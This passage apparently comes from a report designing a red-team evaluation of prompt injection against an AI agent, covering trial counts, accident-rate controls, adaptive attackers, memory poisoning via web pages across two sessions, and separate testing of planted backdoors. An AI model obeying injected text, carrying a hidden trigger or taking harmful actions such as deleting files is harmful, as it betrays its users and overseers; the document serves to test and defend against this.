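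The team also has to allow for accidents. Suppose the agent does the harmful thing in 1% of trials whatever the attacker writes, perhaps because it sometimes deletes the wrong file. The 720 trials would produce about seven accidental successes, probably in seven different cells, and counting every cell with a success would add seven weaknesses that have nothing to do with the attacks. Control trials with harmless text in the same places would estimate the accident rate. The team could also run each successful text 20 more times and count the cell only if the text succeeds at least twice. A text that succeeds only by accident, 1% of the time, would pass this check about 2% of the time, while an attack that works 60% of the time would almost always pass.

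Each cell should contain several different texts. The team could let an adaptive attacker improve the texts within a fixed budget, then measure the best one on fresh trials. The team can't try every combination, because the version of PIAtlas that AutoPI uses has 132 sub-techniques, which make 8,646 pairs even before they are combined with goals and deliveries.

### Memory and backdoor tests

One kind of memory test fits the grid. The team can copy an injected text into the agent's memory, make sure the agent loads it, and then give the agent its task. This is a fifth way to deliver the text, and it adds 18 cells and 180 trials.

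Testing whether a web page can get the text into memory requires a separate design with two sessions. The team resets the machine before each trial but keeps the memory between sessions. The team should label both the page and the saved note, because the agent may rewrite a fake system notice as a plain sentence, in which case the model reads a different construction in the second session from the one the attacker wrote.

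Ten trials per cell are too few for this. An attack that succeeds end to end 6% of the time, as in the earlier arithmetic, has a 54% chance of never succeeding in ten trials. The team would need 49 trials per cell for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, or 882 two-session trials across the 18 combinations of goal and construction.

Backdoors don't fit the grid because a trigger needs no construction, so none of the six columns applies. All 720 trials also involve one user updating prices, so they would set off a hidden trigger only if it happened to appear in that setting.

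The team can still use the scripted model and the planted backdoors described earlier, with a script for each of the three goals. These results belong in a separate table. The scripted runs test the software around the model, and the planted backdoors test the people searching for them, so a success rate that combined either with the 720 trials would not measure any one thing.
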